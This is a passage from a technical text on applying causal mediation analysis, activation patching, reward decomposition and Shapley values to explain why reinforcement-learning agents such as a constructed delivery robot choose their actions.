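Engineers can check positivity by counting cases in the logs. The table gives the condition for the natural indirect effect, which requires some high estimates in an empty corridor. The natural direct effect requires every level of the estimate that occurs in an empty corridor to also occur with a pedestrian in view. If the estimate is always high with a pedestrian in view but only sometimes high in an empty corridor, the logs can meet the condition for the indirect effect but not the one for the direct effect.

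Recording more variables can solve some confounding. If the logs include the time of day, the lighting and the state of the floor, the engineer can compare visits that match on all three. This doesn't work for the danger feature, because the pedestrian changes it.

The formula in the last row is called *cross-world independence*. $Y_{0,m}$ is defined for an empty corridor and $M_1$ for one with a pedestrian, so no log can contain both for the same visit. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, points out that data can't refute this assumption. Experimenters can enforce it only by randomising the mediator, but then they can't see how the cause affects the mediator.

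Miles's main example compares two drug combinations for HIV patients in Nigeria. One combination may control the virus better partly because patients take it more regularly. But the combinations also differ in toxicity, which may make patients skip pills and may affect the virus in other ways. Recording toxicity isn't enough to identify the natural indirect effect, because that would require knowing how toxic both combinations would be for the same patient, and each patient takes only one.

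### A shared feature inflates the indirect effect

In another constructed example, the actor and the collision estimate both use a binary danger feature. The feature is on in 200 of 1,000 visits to an empty corridor and in 800 of 1,000 visits with a pedestrian. The estimate is high in 90% of visits with the feature on and 10% of visits with it off. The robot's chance of taking the detour is 10%, plus 60 percentage points if the feature is on and 10 if the estimate is high.

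A pedestrian therefore raises the share of visits with a high estimate from 26% to 74%. Since a high estimate adds 0.10 to the chance of a detour, the true natural indirect effect is 0.48 × 0.10 = 0.048. The total effect is 0.408, so about 12% of it goes through the estimate.

The logs for the empty corridor give a different impression:

| | Estimate low | Estimate high |
|---|---|---|
| Danger feature off | 720 visits, 72 detours | 80 visits, 16 detours |
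| Danger feature on | 20 visits, 14 detours | 180 visits, 144 detours |
| All visits | 740 visits, 86 detours (12%) | 260 visits, 160 detours (62%) |

An engineer who hasn't recorded the danger feature sees only the bottom row, where a high estimate seems to add 50 percentage points to the chance of a detour. The mediation formula then gives an indirect effect of about 0.24, or 59% of the total. This is five times the true figure, and collecting more logs would make the engineer more confident in it without correcting it.

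Within each of the other two rows, a high estimate adds the correct 10 points. Recording the danger feature would solve the problem here, even though the pedestrian changes that feature, because a high estimate adds the same amount whether the feature is on or off. Miles proves more generally that data can still identify the natural effects if the cause and the mediator do not interact on average. A nonlinear network is not guaranteed to meet this condition.

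### Logs, simulators and full access

How many of these assumptions an engineer needs depends on what the engineer can control.

| Available | What the engineer can set | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour logs | Nothing | All the confounding assumptions |
| Simulator | The scene | Whether something else drives both the estimate and the turn |
| Full access to the network, with a simulator | The scene and the mediator | What the mediator represents, and whether the inserted values are realistic |

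Behaviour logs may not contain the mediator, since many robots don't save their internal estimates. Without those estimates, the engineer can at best measure the total effect.

Running saved scenes in a simulator with and without a pedestrian rules out any shared cause of the pedestrian's presence and either the estimate or the turn. It also shows what the robot would do in each case, which no medical trial can show for a single patient. But the simulator alone does not show what the robot would do in an empty corridor if it had the estimate it would have had with a pedestrian there. The danger feature would produce the misleading 0.24 even in a perfect simulation.

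With full access to a deterministic network, the engineer can compute the missing outcome directly:

1. Run the network on a scene with a pedestrian and save the estimate, $M_1$.
2. Remove the pedestrian, keep everything else the same, and run the network again. The action is $Y_0$.
3. Run the empty scene once more, but replace the estimate with the saved $M_1$ before the actor uses it. The action is $Y_{0,M_1}$.

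The natural indirect effect is the difference between the actions in steps 3 and 2, averaged over many scenes. Interpretability researchers call the replacement of the estimate in step 3 *activation patching*. For the robot with the danger feature, this method would give the correct 0.048 even if nobody knew the feature existed. In step 3, the actor receives the feature's value for an empty corridor together with the estimate for a corridor with a pedestrian, a combination that can't appear in the logs of a single visit.

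The procedure works because the network's computation supplies the causal graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from inputs to outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that setting a value inside such a network and running the rest forward is identical to intervening in a structural causal model. If the policy samples its actions, the engineer can compare the probabilities it assigns to the detour.

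### What full access leaves open

The result depends on where in the network the engineer makes the replacement. In the example, the pedestrian affects the robot's choice only through the danger feature, so replacing the whole layer that contains this feature would reproduce the full effect of 0.408. An engineer who mistook that layer for the collision estimate would report that 100% of the effect goes through the estimate, when the correct figure is 12%. A shared layer may also feed the time and battery estimates, and replacing it would change all of them.

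The direction of the replacement also affects the result, as with the 0.14 and 0.21 in the earlier example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two directions is an interaction between the replaced part and everything that bypasses it. The gap disappears if the rest of the network just adds the two contributions.

They measured the gap in language models by ranking attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their effect in each direction. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task in which the paired prompts differed by a single word. On a task about years, with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 XL it was 0.10. The size of these interactions in a robot's policy is unknown, but the results suggest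 keeping paired scenes as similar as possible and reporting both directions.

A replacement can also create a combination that never occurs in normal use. Suppose that in training the estimate was high only when the danger feature was on. Step 3 would then sometimes give the actor a high estimate with the feature off. The actor would still output an action, but the engineer might learn little from it about how the robot behaves in a real building. This is another form of the positivity problem. The engineer can check for it by counting how often similar combinations occur in ordinary runs.

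The label on the mediator may be wrong. A unit that an engineer calls the "collision estimate" might respond to anything that moves, including people behind a glass wall whom the robot could not hit. Replacing the unit's value would correctly measure its effect on the turn, but the explanation "the robot turned because it predicted a collision" would still be false.

### Controlled and interventional effects

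Engineers without full access can measure alternatives to natural effects. The controlled direct effect is the easiest because its assumptions allow the cause to change confounders, as long as the logs include them. If the estimate is fixed at low, a pedestrian raises the robot's chance of a detour from 0.22 to 0.58, so the controlled direct effect is 0.36. Subtracting this from the total effect leaves 0.048, the part that would disappear if the engineer kept the estimate low.

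In this example the remainder equals the natural indirect effect, but Miles shows that the remainder can be positive even when there is no mediation. Suppose instead that the estimate is high on half of all visits, with or without a pedestrian, and that the robot turns only when the estimate is high and a pedestrian is there. The pedestrian's total effect on turning is 0.5. Keeping the estimate low would remove the whole effect, even though the pedestrian never changes the estimate.

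*Interventional effects* are a popular alternative in medicine and social science. They replace each visit's own estimate with one drawn at random from similar visits. If $G_x$ is a random draw from the distribution of $M_x$ among visits with the same C, the interventional indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IIE}=\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,G_1}]-\mathbb{E}[Y_{0,G_0}]$$

We can identify this effect from logs that include the danger feature, because the random draw means we don't need to know both estimates for the same visit.

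The main objection is Miles's proof that an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero when no individual has an indirect effect. A simple case from *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues* (Yu, Ge and Elwert, 2024) can be adapted to the robot. On half of its visits, a pedestrian raises the estimate, but the estimate doesn't affect the actor's choice. On the other half, a pedestrian doesn't change the estimate, but the actor would detour if the estimate rose. The pedestrian therefore never affects the action through the estimate, so the natural indirect effect is zero. But the interventional effect uses random draws of the estimate, which mix the two kinds of visit. On average, a pedestrian raises the chance of a high estimate by ½, and a high estimate raises the chance of a detour by ½, so the interventional effect is ¼.

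Yu and colleagues derive a formula for this gap. Adapted to an indirect effect measured without the pedestrian, it is

$$\mathrm{NIE}-\mathrm{IIE}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(M_1-M_0,\;Y_{0,1}-Y_{0,0}\big)$$

The two effects agree if the estimate is as likely to affect the turn on the visits where a pedestrian changes the estimate most as on other visits.

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen argued in 2017, before Miles's proof, that an interventional effect would be nonzero without any natural effect only in "extremely unusual settings". *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024) accepts Miles's result but agrees that such cases may be rare, and argues that interventional effects can still be informative about whole populations.

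The defence is weaker than it looks. Yu and colleagues point out that the two effects differ whenever the covariance isn't zero, which may be common. Miles also shows that, even with the extreme case ruled out, the interventional effect can have the wrong sign, although a nonzero value does show that some indirect effect exists. In a robot, a shared danger feature could easily make the covariance nonzero by changing both the estimate and how much the actor relies on it.

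Interventional effects are valid for predicting the results of a planned change. If an engineer plans to change how often the robot produces high estimates, they can use the interventional effect to predict how the detour rate would change if those estimates were assigned at random. The effect doesn't show how the estimate contributes to the robot's turns in normal operation.

Yu and colleagues also offer a test that compares the ordinary total effect with a version that uses random draws throughout. If the totals differ, at least one of the interventional effects must differ from its natural counterpart, but matching totals don't prove that the effects agree. They illustrated the test with data from a trial that gave poor American families housing vouchers. The estimated total effects on mental health were 0.084 with each family's own mediators and 0.002 with random draws, so the interventional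 effects were a poor substitute for the natural ones here.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the data don't determine the natural effect, another option is to calculate *bounds* on the values it could have. A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the answer changes as we vary an assumption that the data can't settle.

Suppose we change the example of the robot with the danger feature so that the estimate matters only when the feature is on, when it raises the chance of a detour from 0.4 to 0.8. The chance is always 0.1 when the feature is off. The feature and the estimate occur as often as before, and the pedestrian still affects the robot only through the feature.

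In an empty corridor, the estimate can affect the turn only if the feature is already on. If it would also be on with a pedestrian there, the estimate doesn't change. An indirect effect therefore arises only on visits where the pedestrian would switch the feature *off*, perhaps by hiding a trolley from view. If q is the share of such visits, a high estimate becomes less likely by 0.8 on those visits, so

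$$\mathrm{NIE}=q\times(-0.8)\times0.4=-0.32\,q$$

The logs show only that q is between 0 and 0.2, because the feature is on in 20% of empty-corridor visits. The natural indirect effect is therefore between −0.064 and 0, so it can't be positive, but the interventional effect is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.038. The test from Yu and colleagues would not detect this difference, because both total effects are 0.396.

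The reverse change again gives a different result. If q is zero, keeping the estimate at its empty-corridor value when a pedestrian appears would lower the chance of a detour by 0.19, about half the total effect.

An engineer whose simulator records the danger feature can measure q, which a doctor would have to guess. The engineer adds a pedestrian to each of 1,000 saved scenes and counts how often the feature switches off. If that happens in 10 scenes, q is about 0.01 and the natural indirect effect is about −0.003.

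### Path-specific effects

The danger feature can also be treated as a mediator. Nguyen and colleagues describe how to divide the total effect into three parts: a direct effect, an effect through the earlier mediator, and an effect through the later mediator that bypasses the earlier one. For the robot, the second part covers everything that goes through the danger feature, including its influence on the collision estimate. All three parts can be identified from data that include every confounder, provided the pedestrian doesn't change any other shared cause of the two mediators and the turn.

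This division doesn't give the full effect through the estimate, because part of that effect passes from the pedestrian through the danger feature to the estimate. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) notes that data generally can't identify natural effects through a later mediator when an earlier mediator affects both the later one and the outcome, even if the earlier one is recorded. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where a collision prediction feeds a delay prediction.

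Díaz (2022), in *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, proposes changing the information that travels along an arrow instead of changing the variable. Studies of hiring discrimination do something similar when researchers send employers identical résumés under different names, which changes what the employer believes about the applicant but not the applicant. For the robot, this could mean giving the estimate a random input about pedestrians while the actor still sees the real corridor. Díaz proves that the resulting measures are zero when a path carries no influence, and that they can be identified from data even when the cause changes some of the confounders. However, they measure the strength of a path, not the natural indirect effect.

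A related method splits the cause into parts that act along different paths. According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025), the resulting *separable effects* can also fail Miles's test, and they pass it only where they equal the natural effect. An engineer with full access to the network doesn't need these substitutes, because they can isolate any path by rerunning parts of the network with different inputs.

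### Repeated decisions

A robot makes many decisions on each trip, and each can affect later ones. A detour at the first junction uses battery charge and changes whom the robot meets later. A low battery may affect both its next collision estimate and its next turn. Earlier decisions can therefore create the kind of confounder that prevents data from identifying natural effects.

*Dynamic mediation analysis* deals with effects that accumulate over time. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, divide the average effect of switching from one policy to another into four parts:

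$$\text{average effect}=\text{immediate direct}+\text{immediate mediated}+\text{delayed direct}+\text{delayed mediated}$$

The immediate parts come from the current action, and the delayed parts come from earlier actions that changed the current state. Data can identify all four if consistency and positivity hold and each action is as good as random given the recorded state.

They applied the method to a study that sent phone notifications to medical interns to improve their mood, either directly or by encouraging activity and sleep. The immediate effects were not statistically significant. The delayed effects, which an analysis of single moments would have missed, were significant and made up most of the total effect.

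In *Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis Under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023), Luo, Shi and colleagues extend this approach to several mediators that affect one another, such as activity, sleep and heart rate. The number of possible paths grows extremely fast with the number of mediators, so they estimate a combined effect for each mediator. They assume linear relationships, randomised notifications and no unobserved confounders. A neural network is unlikely to satisfy the linearity assumption.

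Both papers treat the agent's action as the cause and the reward (here, the intern's mood score) as the outcome. For the delivery robot, their methods could show how a detour affects later rewards, for instance by draining the battery, but not why the robot took the detour.

To study the choice itself, the engineer can replay a single junction from a saved state that includes the robot's memory. The earlier part of the trip is then identical in both runs, so earlier decisions can't confound the comparison. To find delayed effects, the engineer can replace the estimate at one junction, let the rest of the trip run normally, and count how often the robot's later turns change.

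## Test agents that choose by adding component values

Replacing one estimate inside a network is easiest to interpret when the agent has no separate actor and chooses by adding component values. The example below uses the original constructed delivery robot. Its estimates are higher for the detour by 8 on collision, and higher for the corridor by 4 on time and 2 on battery.

### Why the component values carry the whole effect

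With exploration switched off, the robot picks the action

$$a(s)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The state s appears on the right-hand side only inside the component values. With two routes and three components, the choice depends only on six numbers. If an engineer holds all six fixed, adding a pedestrian can't change what the robot does. The component values are therefore a joint mediator: together, they carry the observation's whole effect on the choice. This follows from the choice rule alone, so it holds even if the robot is badly trained and its estimates are wrong.

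Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the term "causal bottleneck" for a point that information must pass through on its way to the output, and sees no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or attention heads. In an agent that chooses by adding component values, those values form a bottleneck by design, and each is labeled with its reward component.

Software around the network can still let the observation affect the route without changing the component values. The robot may have an emergency rule that turns it away whenever a sensor detects something within a metre, or its program may remove blocked routes before comparing totals. To check, the engineer can freeze the component values, change the observation and run the program exactly as deployed. If the route ever changes, something besides the component values affects it.

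If the route never changes, the engineer still has to find out which component the effect passed through and what that component's estimate responds to. The components are easier to separate here than the parts of most networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the networks for different components may share their early layers, but no component's output feeds into another's. So changing the collision values just before they are added leaves the time and battery values unchanged.

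It helps to look at the *lead*, which is the detour's total value minus the corridor's:

$$L(s)=\sum_c\Delta_c(s)$$

Effects on the lead add up. In the earlier example where a pedestrian changed two estimates at once, the lead rose from −4 to +1. The time estimate contributed 2 points and the collision estimate 3, regardless of which changed first. But the choice depends only on whether the lead is above zero. Because of this threshold, the same example gave a mediated share of 0% under one definition and 100% under another.

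### Remove and replace components

The following procedure tests which components a choice depended on:

1. Record every component value and the action, with exploration off.
2. Give all actions the same value on one component, which removes its differences, and add up the totals again.
3. Restore that component, then insert its values from a matched state, such as the same junction with an empty corridor.
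4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each pair of components.
5. Do this for many decisions picked at random, and count how often each change alters the action.
6. Compare the results with what the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) implies.

The procedure gives these totals for the robot's turn. In the empty corridor, the collision values are −1 for the detour and −3 for going straight. "Removed" means both routes get a value of zero.

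| Change | Detour | Straight on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −12 | Detour |
| Collision removed | −9 | −3 | Straight on |
| Time removed | −4 | −10 | Detour |
| Battery removed | −7 | −11 | Detour |
| Time and battery removed | −1 | −9 | Detour |
| Collision and time removed | −3 | −1 | Straight on |
| Collision and battery removed | −6 | −2 | Straight on |
| Collision replaced with its empty-corridor values | −10 | −6 | Straight on |

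The robot goes straight in every row with a changed collision estimate and takes the detour in every other row. This is good evidence that the collision estimate caused the turn.

Once the engineer has recorded the values, removing a component takes only arithmetic, and anyone could work out these rows from the reward difference explanation (RDX). Running the changes through the robot's real software is still worthwhile because it would expose a forgotten weight or an emergency rule. Replacing a component's values also requires its values in another state, which the RDX doesn't include.

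Removal and replacement can give different answers. Removing component c lowers the lead by $\Delta_c(s)$, whereas replacing its values with those from a state s′ lowers the lead by $\Delta_c(s)-\Delta_c(s')$. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) studies the same contrast in an idealised network that sums contributions and decides by the sign of the total. Khemais proves that neither effect limits the size of the other, and constructs cases where every replacement of one contribution reverses the decision but no removal of one contribution does.

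The same construction works for a robot with two components. Suppose that with a pedestrian in view, collision and time each favour the detour by 1, and that in an empty corridor each favours going straight on by 2. With the pedestrian in view, the detour leads by 2. Removing either component reduces the lead to 1, so the robot still takes the detour. Replacing either component's values with those from the empty corridor gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot goes straight on. Both results are correct, because the robot would take the detour if one component didn't distinguish between the routes, but not if one component had its empty-corridor values.

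The closest published precedent is *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025), a study of lying in agents trained to play Coup, a card game in which players can claim to hold cards they don't have. The agents' network estimated separate values for winning, successful challenges, successful lies and baiting opponents into bad challenges. One agent learned to choose actions with a weight of zero on every value except winning. The researchers recorded its actions over 5,000 games, then computed which actions it would have taken if the lying value had a weight of 1 or −1. Either weight would have substantially changed how often it lied.

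They then played new games with different weights on the lying value. At a weight of 1, up to 70% of the agent's actions were lies and it won less often. Negative weights reduced lying to almost nothing and hardly affected its win rate. So the lying value can control the agent's choices when it has weight, but it can't have caused the original lies, because its weight was then zero. The agent must have lied because its estimates of winning were higher for those moves. Explaining the original lies by the lying component would have been wrong, however large that component's bar was.

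The component values still assume that the agent will follow its original policy after the current decision. Removing a component at one junction is therefore a cleaner test than removing it for a whole trip, because over a trip the robot's behaviour would move further and further from that policy. MacGlashan and colleagues add that changing the weights doesn't show what to expect from a policy optimised for the new weights.

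They also define a version of removal for continuous actions such as steering angles. A component's *influence* is the distance between the best actions with and without it. Influence can be low because other components outweigh this one, or because its value is nearly the same for every action, even if that value is large. Finding both best actions takes a lot of computation, so in practice they compare the slopes of the total value with and without the component, at the action the policy chose. These slopes differ by the slope of the removed component, regardless of the other components. The shortcut can therefore give a high score to a component whose removal would barely change the best action.

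### When the MSX and the intervention disagree

An MSX identifies advantages that are sufficient to justify a choice, whereas removing components one at a time identifies those that are necessary for it. The advantages in MSX⁺ outweigh all the disadvantages by themselves, so removing every other advantage can't reverse the choice between the two actions. Removing a disadvantage only increases the chosen action's lead. So if removing a single component reverses the choice, that component must be in MSX⁺.

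Removing a member of MSX⁺ doesn't always reverse the choice. It does so only if that member's advantage is larger than the whole lead. The delivery robot's collision component meets this condition, since its advantage is 8 and the lead is 2.

Now suppose another robot also has a penalty for crowding people. The detour is better by 7 on collision and by 7 on crowding, with the same drawbacks of 4 and 2. Either advantage alone outweighs the drawbacks, so two sufficient sets tie in size and sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties by lexicographic order, which gives {collision} because "collision" comes before "crowding" alphabetically. Yet if either component is removed, the detour still leads by 1 and the robot still turns. It goes straight on only if both are removed. Slightly unequal advantages would make the MSX unique but wouldn't solve the problem. With advantages of 8 and 7, for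 example, the robot would still turn after losing either one.

Removing components in pairs is meant to catch cases where either of two components would have been enough to produce the action. Mueller illustrates the problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one rock at a time suggests that neither broke it.

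Language models have similar backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked these heads above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing heads one at a time scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on what replaced the removed head, while a method that removes heads jointly scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

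The effect of changing several parts of such a network at once is hard to predict. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all 144 attention heads in the same model with their activations from a different prompt, and the model's preference for the right name in a sentence fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads known to handle the task reduced it by 4.75. The other heads raised the preference when those 26 were intact and lowered it when they were replaced. An agent that chooses by adding component values is much easier to test, because each component's effect on the lead stays the same when other components change. Twelve components have 66 pairs and 4,096 possible subsets, and each subset takes only a few additions, so an engineer can test them all.

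Ties can also make the intervention's result differ from what the MSX implies. Suppose the advantages are 6 and 2 and the disadvantages total 6. The larger advantage equals the disadvantages but doesn't exceed them, so both advantages belong to MSX⁺. Removing the smaller one leaves the two actions equal, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties, often by taking the first action in its list. It's best to count these cases separately.

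With more than two actions, removing a component may lead the agent to an action that the MSX did not cover. Suppose the delivery robot could also wait, with a value of −11 for time and 0 for every other component. It would still choose the detour, which totals −10. Time is a drawback of the detour compared with going straight on, so removing it should not change the choice. But without time, waiting totals 0, and the robot waits. An MSX for the detour against waiting would have contained time as the detour's only advantage. The engineer should therefore compute an MSX against every serious alternative and record which action replaces the original one.

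### Choose the baseline

Removing a component makes its value the same for every action. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a part of a network, since nothing makes it neutral. For component values, the exact number doesn't matter as long as it's the same for every action, so setting both routes' collision values to 0 or to −9 has the same effect on the choice. The arbitrary part is the assumption that both routes have the same collision value, which may never be true in this building.

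The result of inserting an average depends on which visits the engineer averages over. If the detour's average collision advantage is 7, inserting it leaves the detour ahead by 1 and the robot still turns. If the average is 5, the detour is behind by 1 and the robot goes straight on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this point about language models. Replacing a part with zero, an average or a value from another input changes it by different amounts, and the data rather than the experimenter determine those amounts.

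The engineer can avoid this problem by gradually varying the collision advantage to find where the choice changes. The delivery robot turns when its collision advantage is above 6. This threshold doesn't depend on a baseline, and it shows how close the decision was. The engineer can then report where real situations fall, such as 8 in the crowded corridor and 2 in the empty one.

### Random choices

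The argument that component values carry the whole effect applies to the robot's preferred action, but some robots don't always take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents still picked an action at random 10% of the time late in training. A robot that did this with two routes would take its less-preferred route on 5% of visits, since half of its random picks would match its preference. No component value caused those less-preferred choices, and an RDX for one of them would have a negative total. Random picks that match the preferred action are harder to spot because their explanations look sensible. They make up about 5% of the visits on which the robot takes its preferred route. The log should therefore record when the robot picked at random.

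Other agents use a *softmax* rule, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability without always choosing the best. For two routes, the probability of the detour is

$$P(\text{detour})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-L/\tau}}$$

where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With τ = 1, the robot's lead of 2 gives the detour a probability of 88%. Removing collision reduces it to 0.2%, and inserting the empty-corridor collision values reduces it to 2%. Removing battery, which counts against the detour, raises the probability to 98%.

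Under this rule, every component with a nonzero difference affects the choice, including those that the MSX omits. With τ = 10, the same lead gives the detour a probability of only 55%, and removing collision lowers it to 35%. The MSX is identical at both temperatures, although the collision estimate has much less effect on the more random robot's choice. For softmax agents, reporting changes in probability makes more sense than counting changed actions.

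### Shapley values

*Shapley values* are a popular way to divide credit when several causes act together. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For reward components, start with all differences removed, restore the components one at a time, and record how much each one changes the result when it returns. A component's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

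$$\phi_c=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{c\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here C is the set of all m components and v(S) is the result when only the components in S keep their differences. This is the only formula that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the total change, interchangeable components must get equal values, a component that never changes the result must get zero, and the values for a weighted sum of games must be the same weighted sum of the individual games' values.

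If the result being divided is the lead, each component always adds its own difference, regardless of order. The Shapley values are then +8 for collision, −4 for time and −2 for battery, the same as the bars of the RDX. So the RDX already divides the lead fairly, but it doesn't divide responsibility for the choice.

To explain the choice, let v(S) be 1 if the robot takes the detour and 0 if it goes straight on. If the robot goes straight on when totals are equal, collision gets all the credit, 1. If it tosses a coin instead, collision gets 5/6 and time and battery get −1/6 each. The robot does the same thing at the junction under both rules, so the difference comes entirely from the tie that occurs when all the components are removed.

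The size of a component's bar can also misrepresent how much the component affects a choice. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

Shapley values work better than single removals for the robot with two sufficient advantages. They give collision and crowding ½ each, whereas removing either one alone has no effect. But they also give ½ each to time and collision in the earlier example, where the robot turns only if a pedestrian changes both estimates. An engineer who wants to stop the robot from turning has to change both estimates in the first case, but only one in the second. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, while the removal results for single components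 and pairs differ, so a report should include the removal results even if it presents the Shapley values first.

Computing exact Shapley values for a dozen components takes little computation, only the 4,096 sums mentioned above. Most published uses in reinforcement learning give credit to features of the state, such as position or speed. This is much harder because it requires working out what the agent would do without knowing each feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Simsek, 2025) describes the amount of computation as an obstacle and proposes a faster approximation.

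Crediting features can show what a component's estimate depends on, but the credit must be for the right quantity. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that applying the method to a value function explains the function's predictions, not the agent's behaviour. This matters even when an agent chooses by its values. For example, a heavy parcel might lower the delivery robot's battery value for both routes by 5. The parcel would then get a lot of credit for the battery values but have no effect on the choice of route. Crediting features for the difference between the two routes' values would avoid this mistake.

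### Does the collision estimate respond to collisions?

The collision estimate can cause the turn and still be mislabelled, like the earlier unit that responded to people behind a glass wall. The label "collision" comes from the reward that trained the estimate. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that reward decomposition doesn't show which parts of the state each component's value depends on. If yellow stripes marked every crowded junction in the training buildings, an estimate based on stripes would have been just as accurate there as one based on people.

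Lu and colleagues train an agent to extract a separate set of features for each reward component. The training favours features that are sufficient to predict the component's reward, contain little other information and overlap little with the features for other components. These features show more than the component's value alone. But if stripes and crowds always appeared together, the stripes alone could meet all three criteria, so the method might select them and leave out the people.

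Separating the two requires situations in which they differ. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "proxy-distinguishing" situations. In its example, an agent should go to a piece of cheese, but going to the corner works almost as well during training because the cheese is rarely anywhere else. Lu and colleagues describe a similar test by Atrey and colleagues on the video game Breakout. Maps of the agent's most important inputs had highlighted a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at tunnels. When the researchers mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting vanished, which was evidence against that explanation.

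For the delivery robot, the engineer can build four versions of the same saved junction, with and without people and with and without a stripe. In this constructed example, the numbers are the detour's advantage on the collision estimate. The robot turns when this advantage is above 6:

| Scene | Estimate follows people | Estimate follows the stripe | Estimate follows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, no stripe | +2, straight on | +2, straight on | +2, straight on |
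| Empty, stripe | +2, straight on | +8, detour | +5, straight on |
| Crowded, no stripe | +8, detour | +2, straight on | +5, straight on |
| Crowded, stripe | +8, detour | +8, detour | +8, detour |

The first and last rows are the only ones that occurred in training, and only the middle rows can distinguish the three robots. Recording the estimate as well as the route is important because the third robot goes straight on in both middle rows even though the stripe raises its estimate by 3 points. An engineer who recorded only the route might conclude that the stripe alone has no effect.

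Calling the stripe a cue and the people a hazard assumes that the engineer knows which of them affects collisions. The engineer can find out by running the policy forward from each scene. People are a hazard if adding them changes the collision penalties the robot later receives, and the stripe is merely a cue if adding it doesn't change them, with the robot's route held fixed. The result is less certain if pedestrians in the real building behave differently near stripes, because a stripe could then affect collisions directly.

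The stripe may have affected other estimates too, especially if the components share early layers. To test whether the turn depended on the collision estimate, the engineer can take the empty scene with a stripe and replace only the collision values with those from the empty scene without a stripe. If a robot that had turned then goes straight, its response to the stripe depended on the collision estimate. In that case, the explanation "it turned because of its collision estimate" is true of that robot, even though the estimate was wrong, while "it turned because people were in the way" is false.

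This test covers only the cues that someone thought to include. A broader search could generate many scenes and look for those where the collision estimate differs most from the penalties in simulation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* supports a related approach. It argues that if a policy ignores the true goal, choosing environments where its reward falls furthest below that of the best possible policy will turn up situations that distinguish the proxy goal from the true one.

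*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training can help agents distinguish the reward from things that merely accompany it. In the agents it examined, the actor and the critic had learned to follow different proxies. If the delivery robot had a separate actor, testing whether stripes change its collision estimate wouldn't show whether the actor also responds to them.

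## Test agents with a separate policy network

When a separate actor chooses the route, adding up the critic's component values again can no longer explain the choice, because the actor doesn't take those values as input. To find out why this robot turned, the engineer has to experiment on the actor.

### Changing the critic leaves the action as it was

In a constructed test, an engineer changes the critic's collision estimate for the corridor from −9 to 0. A robot that chooses actions by adding component values would now go straight on. The robot with a separate actor still takes the detour, so the natural indirect effect through the critic's estimate is zero, no matter how accurate that estimate is.

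This follows from how the software passes information, so it's worth checking on the deployed robot. The engineer can run the same recorded scenes twice with the same random numbers, overwriting the critic's output the second time. If any action changes, something is using the critic. Some agents, including one of the world-model agents described earlier, draw several candidate actions from the actor and take the one with the highest critic value. The critic then affects the choice among the candidates, and the tests for agents that add component values apply to that last step. If a robot keeps learning after deployment, the critic will also change later versions of its actor, an effect that replaying a frozen copy won't reveal.

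The engineer should overwrite the critic's final output, not its inner layers. Many agents have a shared network, or *trunk*, that processes the observation for both the actor and the critic. A change to the trunk can alter the action without passing through the critic.

### What SAC-D provides

MacGlashan and colleagues call their version of soft actor-critic with component values SAC-D. Their first attempt, SAC-D-Naive, performed significantly worse than ordinary SAC, partly because of how SAC guards against overestimated values. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as its target. The naive version did this separately for each component. Suppose one critic estimates −2 for time and −9 for collision, and the other estimates −4 and −6. Their totals are −11 and −10, but taking the lower estimate for each component gives −4 and −9, a total of −13 that neither critic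 predicted. SAC-D instead takes all its component values from the critic with the lower total, which is the first critic in this example.

A second change uses a method called CAGrad to handle components whose training updates conflict. CAGrad adjusts each update to help the component that would otherwise improve least.

The researchers compared these versions with SAC in eight simulated control environments, including Lunar Lander, two versions of a two-legged walker and a walking robot called Ant. The rewards were already sums of parts, so exposing the parts didn't change the tasks. The researchers kept SAC's published settings and averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the effect of unusually good or bad runs. Overall, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, though its scores varied more. It did significantly better on the harder two-legged walker task, which has obstacles.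 In Ant, SAC-D without CAGrad did worse than every other version. The researchers traced this to episodes that rarely ended, which caused large value errors and severe conflicts between updates.

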